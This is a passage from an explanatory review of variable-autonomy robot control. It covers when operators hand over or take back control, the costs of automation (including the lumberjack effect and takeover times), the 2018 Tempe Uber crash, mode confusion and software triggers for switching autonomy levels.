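Kirlik concludes that many of those who avoided the autopilot may have acted appropriately, but this doesn't show that they reasoned well. His model describes what a well-adapted pilot would do, and he could not measure the penalty for delay precisely. Still, he cites an earlier flight simulation by Berg and Sheridan in which people also avoided an autopilot because engaging it wasn't worth the time and effort. In the journal version, *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993), Kirlik argues more generally that an aid removes some demands on the operator but creates others, because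 somebody has to program, engage and disengage it.

Operators may leave a robot's autonomy off because they distrust it, overrate their own driving, or find that it takes too long to start. Demonstrating what the robot can do might reduce distrust, but it wouldn't make autonomy quicker to start. Startup time should put off fewer operators if the robot starts driving after one button press and one click than if they have to enter a route point by point.

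### What makes robot operators switch

Many operators have a preferred level and switch only when they have a reason. The Birmingham group ran a later experiment in which a simulated robot had to find a victim in a 24 by 24 metre arena and return. The robot and the operator faced the same kinds of disturbance as in the earlier maze. Ten people worked under human-initiative control and ten others under mixed-initiative control, each doing five runs.

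In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) report that people under human-initiative control used autonomy for about 84% of the first run and 79% of the fifth. The average hardly changed, but the standard deviation across participants rose from about 8 to 24 percentage points. With practice, some people apparently settled on much less autonomy than others.

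An operator who prefers one level may still switch often. Somebody who uses autonomy 80% of the time could do so in one long stretch or in twenty short ones. *Human-initiative variable autonomy* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats the preferred level, the time spent in each level and the frequency of switches as separate measures. In the group's mixed-initiative study, individual switching habits were fairly stable.

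Operators can switch modes because of the situation, before anything goes wrong. Kirlik had the impression that the two people who alternated between modes flew the scout by hand when they needed precision, because the map cursor was sometimes too coarse to place it close enough to its cargo. The Birmingham participant who switched 37 times used the joystick to steer around sharp corners. In both cases, people seem to have learned what the machine did poorly.

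Otherwise, operators wait for a visible loss of performance. The sensor noise in the Birmingham experiments was easy to see because it scattered the laser reflections on the operator's map. Real faults don't always show on a screen, and a robot exploring the wrong tunnel may look as if it is working well.

Personality might also affect how willing people are to hand over control. Locus of control is the degree to which people believe that events in their lives depend on their own actions ("internal") or on luck and powerful others ("external"). Chiou, McCabe and colleagues measured it in the same experiment. Under human-initiative control, people with a more internal locus of control reported less trust in the robot (rank correlation −0.67). However, they did not switch significantly more or less often, or spend significantly less time in autonomy.

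This is weak evidence about personality, because it comes from ten people and the researchers compared so many pairs of measures that one correlation of this size could be due to chance. No participant had a strongly external locus of control. Two earlier shared-control experiments, cited by Chiou and colleagues, suggest that personality can matter when the machine keeps adjusting what the operator does. In one, people with an internal locus took longer to drive an obstacle course. In the other, the operators with the most internal locus gave the most commands and had many conflicts with the robot.

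Trust ratings did not predict the use of autonomy in the Birmingham experiment either, which seems to contradict Lee's results. But nearly everybody trusted the robot (4.4 out of 5 on average under human-initiative control) and let it drive most of the time, so there was little variation to explain. The Birmingham team also averaged each person's ratings over five runs, whereas Lee tracked changes from one trial to the next. A person can use autonomy more when their trust rises, even if people with higher average trust don't use it more than others.

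### Training and expertise

The Birmingham participants had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to pass an obstacle course without a collision before the first run. They were still improving when the experiment ended after about 75 minutes. Under human-initiative control, their average time fell from 290.8 seconds in the first run to 280.1 in the fifth. They were still significantly slower than one of the experimenters, who knew the robot well and took 273 seconds.

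It's unclear whether they also learned to choose better. The average number of switches per run fell from 4.7 to 3.0. This change was not statistically significant, but with ten people the experiment could easily have missed a real one. The skilled experimenter switched four times and let the robot drive for 63% of the run, less than most participants did. The participants may therefore have overused the autonomy, though this comparison relies on a single run by one person.

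All the collisions happened during teleoperation, but that doesn't necessarily mean taking over was the wrong decision. People may take the joystick mainly in the most difficult places, where collisions are more likely.

Real operators may get less training than these participants. Chiou and colleagues cite a rescue study by Marble and others in which people had 20 minutes to get used to the system. Marble's team admitted that this wasn't enough, but called it realistic because an operator might train once and then seldom use the robot. Some of their participants rejected the autonomous modes, possibly because they had too little training in them. The Birmingham participants also knew that sensor noise and a distracting task were coming, though not when. It is unclear how well this kind of training prepares people for a fault they have never seen.

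In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how experience affects when people step in. Their 27 participants supervised a simulated tracked robot that explored four tunnel systems by itself. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics but were new to this simulator and mission, and five were experienced. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so all participants saw the same behaviour until they intervened.

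Participants could intervene once per tunnel system, by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnels the robot would have explored. Setting a waypoint did not change the robot's level of autonomy, because the robot still drove itself there. But participants had to judge whether the robot needed help yet, much as an operator does when considering whether to take over.

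The researchers built a failure into each tunnel system, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. They measured each intervention against a baseline of ten seconds after the robot got stuck there. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, whose interventions came closer to the failure. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall or returning to areas it had already covered. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem by itself.

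The early interventions achieved little. The robot explored significantly more after experienced and intermediate participants intervened than it did alone, but not after novices intervened. Experienced participants also pointed the robot away from trouble, while others sometimes sent it on a detour or into a narrow tunnel.

In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. The robot kept moving, so it showed none of the signs the novices relied on, and most of the other participants missed it too.

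Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8), while intermediate participants gave only 4.2, though only 19 people answered the question. In Lee's model, such unearned self-confidence leads to underuse because it raises C without improving the person's control. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices.

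Jiang and colleagues had only five experienced participants, and their analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The task also rewarded patience, because getting stuck in the simulated tunnel only delayed the robot. If the robot had been sliding towards a shaft, the novices' early interventions might have been better.

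### Choosing how much the machine explains

Operators may also have to decide how much they want to know about a machine's work before deciding whether to accept it. Tatasciore and colleagues studied this choice in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Participants picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The software recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time.

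At the low setting, participants saw how much weight the software gave to each factor. At the high setting, they also saw which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores, so they could look for mistakes. Participants chose the setting themselves for a third of the missions. They picked the high one for 39% of these missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it didn't make them wait any longer.

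Participants were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose the setting than when the researchers fixed it at high. In the first experiment, they accepted correct advice 91% of the time when they could choose, 92% at the high setting and 88% at the low one. But the extra information also made them more willing to agree with the software in general, and they did not reject significantly more of its wrong advice.

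This is a weak test of the value of choosing, because choice can't improve results if both settings work equally well, and the high setting was not significantly more accurate than the low one in either experiment. But Tatasciore and colleagues found a benefit of the high setting when they pooled these experiments with their earlier ones, so the choice probably mattered a little. Their participants were also students who were still improving at the task.

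The experiments test the choice of information, not of autonomy. At both settings the software gave advice and the person decided, so the division of work never changed. The results are still relevant to whether people know when they need help. Participants sensibly chose the high setting more often for missions they had rated as difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% of high-risk missions, against 37% of low-risk ones). An operator who chose a robot's level of autonomy in the same way would consider how difficult the driving was but ignore what a collision might do.

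Having to choose the setting may also add to the operator's workload. In the first experiment, participants found the missions more demanding when they had to choose. In the second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, there was no significant difference.

### Weighing the mistakes against the effort

A simple model can combine the costs of overuse, underuse and choosing. Suppose that the robot is the better driver in a share q of situations and the operator is better in the rest. Driving by hand when the robot would do better costs A on average. Leaving the robot to drive when the operator would do better costs B. The operator wrongly drives by hand in a share f of the situations that suit the robot, and wrongly leaves the robot in charge in a share m of the others. Choosing costs k each time, in effort and delay. The average cost per situation is then:

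- operator choice: q·f·A + (1 − q)·m·B + k
- permanent autonomy: (1 − q)·B
- permanent teleoperation: q·A

In this example, A = 10, B = 100, f = 0.2, m = 0.3 and k = 2. These invented values fit a job in which needless manual driving wastes time and needless autonomy causes damage.

| Share of situations that suit the robot (q) | Operator choice | Permanent autonomy | Permanent teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
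| 0.80 | 9.6 | 20 | **8** |
| 0.90 | **6.8** | 10 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 4.56 | **2** | 9.8 |

At q = 0.9, operator choice gives the lowest loss, even though the operator misses three in ten of the situations in which they should take over. At q = 0.98, permanent autonomy gives less than half the loss of operator choice. The operator's judgment is just as good, but there are now few failures to prevent and many more chances to interfere unnecessarily. At q = 0.8, the robot is the wrong driver so often that never using autonomy gives a lower loss than operator choice. With these numbers, operator choice is best only when q is between about 0.84 and 0.94.

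Operator choice beats permanent autonomy when

(1 − q)·(1 − m)·B > q·f·A + k.

The left side is the harm the operator prevents by taking over when they should. The right side is the harm from needless takeovers plus the harm from choosing itself. At q = 0.98, the operator prevents 1.4 units of harm per situation but adds 3.96. Training and faster controls could reverse this. If f fell to 0.05 and k to 0.5, operator choice would result in 1.59 units of harm per situation, less than the 2 under permanent autonomy.

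The studies of operators suggest what affects these quantities, though none measured all five in a real job. Misplaced self-confidence and slowly recovering trust raise f. Failures that look like normal operation raise m, as when the robot took the wrong turning in the tunnel. Kirlik's slow autopilot is a case of high k. It also shows that an operator can lower k by settling on one mode instead of choosing each time, which the model doesn't allow for.

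The model's average B also hides rare catastrophes. Suppose that one in 200 wrong uses of autonomy causes a loss of 100,000 instead of 100. The average B rises to about 600, and at q = 0.98 the average losses per situation become 7.56 for operator choice, 12 for permanent autonomy and 9.8 for permanent teleoperation. Operator choice now has the lowest loss, because of an event that permanent autonomy would cause about once in 10,000 situations. About nine in ten trials of 1,000 situations would not include such an event. Needless takeovers can have rare catastrophic results too, so A may be just as hard to estimate. Where a mistake could kill someone, many people would reject a comparison of averages altogether.

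Another simplification is to assume that the operator's mistakes don't depend on the robot's. In the Birmingham maze this was true by design, because the sensor noise and the card task never overlapped. In a burning building, smoke may block both the robot's laser and the operator's camera, so the robot would need help just when the operator is least able to give it.

Finally, the model keeps f and m fixed while q changes, but operators adapt to their robot. As a robot improves, operators may trust it more and make fewer needless takeovers, which lowers f. But when q rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the situations that call for a takeover drop from one in ten to one in fifty. The operator then gets less practice at recognising them, which may raise m, and complacency may raise it further.

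## Loss of awareness while the robot works, and taking control back

An operator can get worse at deciding when to take over because the robot works well. Suppose a rescue operator hands over the driving, watches the robot cross twenty corridors without a mistake, and begins to read messages while it drives. In the next corridor the robot heads for a hole in the floor, and the operator has to look up, work out where the robot is and steer by hand for the first time in an hour.

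### From watching to losing track

A run without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. A robot that fails in one corridor in a hundred has a 37% chance of crossing a hundred corridors without failing, and a robot that fails in one in a thousand has a 90% chance. An operator who has watched a robot cross a hundred corridors without failing can't tell which of the two it is, although one fails ten times as often.

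An operator who checks less often misses more faults. If the operator looks at the screen a fifth of the time, and small faults show only while they are happening, the operator sees about one fault in five. The robot then seems five times as reliable as it is, which looks like a reason to check even less, so even a conscientious operator can become complacent. Some reduction in checking is also sensible, because handing over the driving would save little effort if the operator still had to follow every turn.

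Operators who check on a robot less often soon know less about the situation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that drivers who do other things while the car drives have worse situation awareness than those who drive manually. A highly automated car leaves the driver free to look elsewhere, while adaptive cruise control only regulates speed and distance, so the driver must still watch the road. The evidence is less clear for cars that steer but require the driver to keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, since only some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

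Manual skill fades more slowly, over weeks or months without practice, so researchers can't observe much of the decline in a laboratory session. But a report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists skill loss, complacency and lost situation awareness among the problems that often arise in highly automated systems.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how these problems combine in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control. She argued that designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators mostly watch for faults and take over when the automation can't cope. People are bad at watching a display where almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cited research that put the limit at about half an hour even for motivated people. Taking over requires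 skills that fade without use, and operators have to do it when something unusual has gone wrong, which is harder to handle than normal operation. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training, because its operators get so little practice.

Her argument is a problem for operator authority in particular, because after a long period of autonomy the operator has as much authority as before but less of the knowledge that justified it. By then, the trust in Lee's model comes from uneventful runs, and the self-confidence comes from driving that may be months old. Even an operator whose trust and self-confidence were both accurate would still need to know what the robot is facing now.

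### The trade-off between routine work and failures

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested which functions a person can safely give up. Thirty people performed a simulated control task that changed as they worked. The task had four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The researchers varied which functions the person and the computer performed, and made the automation fail several times.

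People gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

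These results fit only part of Bainbridge's argument. People were worse at recovering from failures when they had stopped acting, as she would predict, but their awareness did not simply fall as the computer did more. Someone who no longer has to compare options may have more attention left for the display.

In a 2014 review, Onnasch and others looked for a general pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated this ranking with the results. The degree of automation rises if the machine does more at one stage of the task or takes over a later stage.

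| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Human factors researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The routine benefit is well supported (p < 0.001), but the evidence on breakdowns is weaker (p = 0.03). Five of the nine experiments showed worse performance after a breakdown, three showed almost no relation and one pointed the other way. The situation awareness result only just reached significance in a one-sided test, and the workload result narrowly missed it. The correlations measure how consistently the results change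 with automation, not how large the changes are, so a correlation of −0.34 doesn't mean that people perform 34% worse.

Endsley and Kaber's experiment is one of the 18, and its correlation for recovery is close to zero (0.025). This is probably because the harm depended on which function the computer performed, which a single ranking from less to more automation doesn't show.

The reviewers suspected that the greatest danger comes when automation goes beyond analysing the situation and starts to choose the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and its correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90, though the second figure seems to rest on only two of the experiments. The reviewers' suspicion is still plausible, because people who choose an action have to understand the situation first. They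 recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern. They also doubt that any medium level of automation brings its benefits without drawbacks.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on a simulated weapon. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation.

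In one experiment in the review, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm at different stages of automation, in routine and abnormal situations. Of all the experiments in the review, theirs showed the strongest links between automation and better routine performance, lower workload and lost situation awareness. The level of automation that feels easiest and gives the best routine results may therefore leave the operator least able to tell when to switch to another level.

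### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Few of these experiments used professionals, so Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with software that provided one of three degrees of automation. At some point, a valve failed to close.

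With more automation, the crews did better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness and were not significantly worse at handling the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems. They had already argued that complex technology differs in kind from simple technology and is too unpredictable for designers to deduce performance from a general rule.

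Wickens and Onnasch, who both worked on the 2014 review, responded with two other researchers in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They object that the simulator study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator, the valve broke while the software that helped the crew kept working. More help from working software could easily make a crew better at dealing with a broken valve.

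They also question the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important different plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether it is open. They further object that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in the failure, and possibly too few crews to detect a difference. The operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

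The objection about the valve seems to defeat the claim that the experiment refutes the lumberjack effect. The same distinction applies to a robot, where a jammed wheel is an equipment failure and mistaking a hole for solid floor is a failure of the navigation software. Good navigation software leaves the operator free to deal with the wheel, but the operator may not be watching when the software makes that mistake. The simulator result is still useful for equipment failures such as jammed wheels, because it suggests that trained crews can handle broken equipment while software does much of their work.

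Other nuclear research gives some support to the model's account of awareness. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures let operators perform well with less mental workload but reduced their situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it unresolved whether the effect applies in real work settings. To learn the size of the effect for a rescue robot, designers would have to make the robot's own navigation fail in a trial and see how its trained operators recover, because they can't infer it from either side's results.

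### How long a takeover takes

To take back control, an operator whose attention has wandered has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and then find and move the controls. With a remote robot, communication delay makes this take longer, because the camera image takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to reach the robot.

Nearly all the measurements come from cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times in their data ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. The table gives differences between conditions within the same studies.

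| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, against no such device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, against no other task | 0.29 s slower |
| Any alert, against no alert | 0.58 s faster |
| Alert with sound, against a visual alert only | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s faster |

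The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The gain on the second takeover matters for real work because a participant who has just had one takeover expects another, while an operator whose robot last failed months ago is more like a participant facing a first takeover.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to resume control when they had more time available. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20 seconds on average. People use the time they have, so these measurements reflect both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. The 20-second average therefore doesn't show that drivers needed that long.

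A quick takeover may also be a bad one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as fast. They add that averages don't show the individuals who took much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers.

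The figures may not apply to remote robots. Drivers feel the car move and can see to the side, whereas a rescue operator may have only one narrow camera view. Most drivers also have years of practice, while few people have steered a tracked robot or a mechanical arm for that long. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes two ways to supervise robots remotely: watching camera feeds continuously or responding to alerts. An operator who responds to an alert may not know at first where the robot is or what it was doing.

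These differences should make robot takeovers slower, but others help the operator. Many ground robots are slower than cars and can safely stop, and their operators may be professionals who have practised takeovers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so the car figures aren't close to field data even for cars. For robots, they are best treated as a rough starting value until there are results from trials with the actual robot and its operators.

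### Eight metres from a hazard

In a hypothetical example, a robot travelling at 2 m/s detects a hazard 8 m ahead, which it will reach in 4 s if nobody intervenes. Communication takes 0.5 s in total, the operator needs 3 s to take over, and the robot then needs 1 s to stop. The total is 4.5 s, or 0.5 s more than the time available.

Comparing the times is slightly too pessimistic, because a robot that is braking covers less ground. The gap left between the robot and the hazard is

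R − v(d + t) − vs/2,

where R is the distance at detection, v the speed, d the communication delay, t the takeover time and s the time to stop with steady braking. Here the robot travels 7 m before it starts to brake and 1 m while braking, so it stops exactly at the hazard. The operator has no margin at all.

Takeover times also vary around their average. In studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was about 12% above the median, because a few very slow responses raise the mean. The last column of the table estimates how often the robot would hit the hazard if the robot operator's times were equally skewed and followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times. With a mean of 3 s, about 40% of takeovers would then take longer than 3 s, and one in twenty would take longer than 5.9 s.

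| Change to the example | Time available | Time needed | Gap left | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 s | 4.5 s | 0 m | 40% |
| Communication delay of 0.25 s | 4 s | 4.25 s | 0.5 m | 34% |
| Brakes that stop the robot in 0.5 s | 4 s | 4 s | 0.5 m | 34% |
| Average takeover of 2 s | 4 s | 3.5 s | 2 m | 14% |
| Detection at 12 m | 6 s | 4.5 s | 4 m | 10% |
| Speed of 1 m/s | 8 s | 4 s | 4.25 m | 2% |

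Halving the communication delay or the braking time hardly helps, because the operator's response accounts for most of the total time. A quicker response restores some margin, and an audible alert might produce one. Earlier detection helps more, but it requires better sensors or clearer air. Driving at half speed helps most, because the robot covers less ground in every part of the sequence. It costs nothing to install, but the search takes twice as long.

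The operator's state can also remove the margin. If the average takeover took 5 s because the operator was holding a radio and reading a map, the robot would reach the hazard at full speed before the operator touched the joystick. According to reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite, a warning of less than 7 s is too short for a fully distracted driver, and 10 s is adequate. To give 10 s of warning at 2 m/s, the robot would have to detect the hazard 20 m ahead, which may be impossible in smoke or around a corner. A robot used in such places therefore needs automatic braking or some other safeguard that works without the operator.

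### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

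The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second at this point, to prevent needless emergency stops and give the operator time to act. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

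That alert came too late for anyone to use, since the shortest average takeover time in the driving studies, 0.69 seconds, is more than three times as long as the warning it gave. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late for a driver with the overall average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The operator could have prevented the crash only by seeing Herzberg without a prompt from the machine. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the force of the impact.

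The operator had been looking at a personal phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber also kept Volvo's own automatic emergency braking off whenever the test system was driving.

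The operator had the authority to take over at any moment, but this didn't protect Herzberg because the operator wasn't watching. The design depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which Bainbridge had said people can't do. The Board already knew about this problem. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, it had recommended better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018, *Adaptive automation*).

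The crash shows that a company can't count an operator as a safeguard without checking that the operator is monitoring the car. An accident report covers only a case in which the last safeguard failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often attentive operators prevent a test car from crashing.

### Being wrong about the current level

In mode confusion, the operator is wrong about the robot's current level of autonomy or setting, unlike the Tempe operator, who knew that the car was driving itself. A confused operator may give a sensible command that has the wrong effect. For example, a rescue operator who thinks the robot is driving autonomously may look away while it keeps moving under the last joystick command. An operator who thinks the joystick is active may push it left and not understand why the robot turns right.

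In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators considered confusion between two autopilot modes a likely explanation, though they could not prove it. The autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. In angle mode "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, while in vertical speed mode "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep as the planned descent. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with all four digits.

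Human-initiative control makes this kind of mistake less likely but can't rule it out. The Strasbourg pilots selected the mode themselves, and an operator can forget a choice made twenty minutes earlier or touch the joystick by accident. Where software can also change the autonomy level, the operator has to keep track of its changes too.

A permanent display of the current autonomy level helps if the operator looks at it. Cabrall and colleagues put a coloured bar on the dashboard of a simulated car. Green meant that the automation was steering, yellow that the driver was about to get the steering back, and red that the driver had it. In one condition, the software handed the steering to any of the 31 participants who looked away for 1.5 seconds, an extreme version of the triggers meant to keep operators engaged. The bar turned yellow only 0.75 seconds before the handover, while the participant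 was changing a CD beside the wheel. In another condition, the software took over the steering from distracted drivers. The car's largest deviation from the centre of its lane was greater when distracted drivers got the steering than when the software took it.

The driving studies suggest adding sound to such a display, since an operator who is looking elsewhere can still hear it. Sound alone leaves the operator to work out what has happened. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, recommend clear signals of when and why control changes hands, with ample warning. A rescue operator who gets the message "Laser blocked by smoke, you have control in ten seconds" knows what to look for, which a beep and a red light would not make clear. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which describes tests of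 this approach in a nuclear simulator, gives the broader principle that people should be able to see directly the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals and current actions.

The position of the controls can mislead an operator too. In the simulated car, the steering wheel did not turn with the automation, so when a driver got control back, the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's position. A joystick that moved with the robot's own steering would avoid this jump and let operators feel whether they or the robot was steering.

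When a robot is remote, the operator's screen can also show the wrong level of autonomy. If the operator presses the button for autonomy but the message gets lost in thick concrete, a screen that shows the *requested* level will display "autonomy" while the robot is still waiting for joystick input. The screen should therefore show the level that the robot last confirmed and how long ago it did so. If that was ten seconds ago, the operator knows to check before looking away.

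## Switching by the robot, and by robot and operator together

An operator who is answering the radio or has lost track of the robot will struggle to choose its level of autonomy well. Software can check the robot many times a second throughout the job, so it might detect a need to change the level that a distracted operator would miss. The software needs a trigger, which is an event or measurement that makes it change the level.

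### What can trigger a switch

The simplest trigger is an event the designers specify in advance. For example, a rescue robot could hand the driving to its operator whenever it reaches a staircase. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, used an event trigger in a simulated wilderness search. Their robots began a closer sweep of an area once the supervisor confirmed that an object found there belonged to a missing person. Operators can easily learn when an event trigger will act, but it doesn't respond to events the designers didn't foresee.

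A performance trigger responds to how well the work is going, such as how fast the robot is approaching its destination. It can catch trouble that nobody predicted, but only after performance has started to drop. *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight simulation by Parasuraman and others in which results were better when software divided the tasks according to the operator's performance than when the division was fixed.

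Physiological triggers use signals from the operator's body, such as heart rate or electrical brain activity recorded from the scalp (electroencephalogram, or EEG). These signals can change before performance does, because people often keep up their performance for a while by working harder. Ramesh and colleagues report that an EEG system built by Prinzel and others reduced errors and self-reported workload compared with a control group.

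Software can also use a model of the operator or the robot to predict when a switch will be needed. Chiou and colleagues describe a proposal by Bruemmer and others for software that would track how often the operator gives commands and how many of them are dangerous, and treat both as signs that the operator is in difficulty. Prediction allows a switch before anything goes wrong, but it causes unnecessary switches if the model is poor.

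The NRC's review of adaptive automation found that systems with triggers generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found that these systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members. Neither finding shows that software picks better moments to switch than an operator would.

### From a raised heart rate to a useful switch

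Evidence that an operator's condition has changed does not show that switching the robot's level of autonomy would help. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) divides the inference from one to the other into steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

If a rescue operator's heart rate seems to rise while they steer the robot, the sensor may have slipped, so the software first needs to check the signal. If the reading is right, the operator could be overloaded, frightened or absorbed in the work. Even an overloaded operator may go on driving well, so the software also needs to predict whether the driving will get worse. If it will, switching to autonomy helps only if the robot would drive better in that place and the switch doesn't confuse the operator.

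Small losses at each step add up, so even if a detector recognises nine in ten cases of operator overload, switching control to the robot at each alarm can still fail to help most of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator is overloaded in 50 of every 1,000 minutes. The detector catches 45 of these but also raises a false alarm in a tenth of the other 950 minutes, which makes 140 alarms in all. If the robot would drive better in 60% of the overloaded minutes and in none of the others, switching would help after only 27 of the 140 alarms, or about one in five.

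Vogl cites a comparison by Lagu and others (2013) in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did. The benefits varied from task to task, and Vogl warns that more interventions are not necessarily better.

A switch also changes the signal that caused it. When the robot takes over the driving, the operator's heart rate may fall. Software that reacted only to heart rate would then hand the driving back, and the heart rate would rise again. Vogl therefore asks for rules on when an intervention starts, how long it lasts and when it ends.

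His proposed system doesn't always need to identify what the operator is feeling. In a hypothetical example, a pilot's gaze narrows, her radio replies slow down and the aircraft begins to drift during an instrument approach. The software can't determine whether she is tired or overloaded, but it can forecast from these signs that she may leave the approach path within 30 seconds. It postpones an unimportant reminder but doesn't take over the flying, because the forecast doesn't show that taking over would help.

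Vogl demands stronger evidence for interventions that shift more control. By that standard, changing a robot's level of autonomy needs much better evidence than postponing a reminder. He adds that if the software can't make a reliable forecast, it must not treat this as a sign that the operator is safe. Nobody has yet tested whether his checks improve results, and he accepts that they aren't worth their complexity unless they do.

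### How the Birmingham switcher works

The switcher that Chiou and colleagues built in Birmingham measures how far the robot falls behind an ideal run, whether the operator or the robot is in control. It uses no signals from the operator's body.

The ideal comes from a route planner that works on a map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles. The planner, which the team calls the expert, finds the shortest path to the destination and keeps calculating how fast the robot should be moving along it. The software then subtracts the robot's actual speed:

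e(t) = expert speed − actual speed.

This raw error can jump for a moment without anything being wrong. The software therefore smooths it with a running average in which recent readings count for more than old ones:

E(t) = α·e(t) + (1 − α)·E(t−1).

The team set α to 0.06, so each updated average is 6% new reading and 94% previous average. In the first version, the software changed the level whenever E rose above 0.07 m/s, regardless of who was driving.

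Suppose E is zero when the robot gets stuck, and the raw error then stays at 0.1 m/s, the maximum in this system. After one reading E is only 0.006, so a single bad reading has almost no effect. E rises to 0.046 after ten readings and 0.069 after 19, then crosses the threshold at the 20th, when it reaches 0.071. With a constant error of 0.08 m/s, E would take 34 readings to cross the threshold, and with 0.07 m/s it never would.

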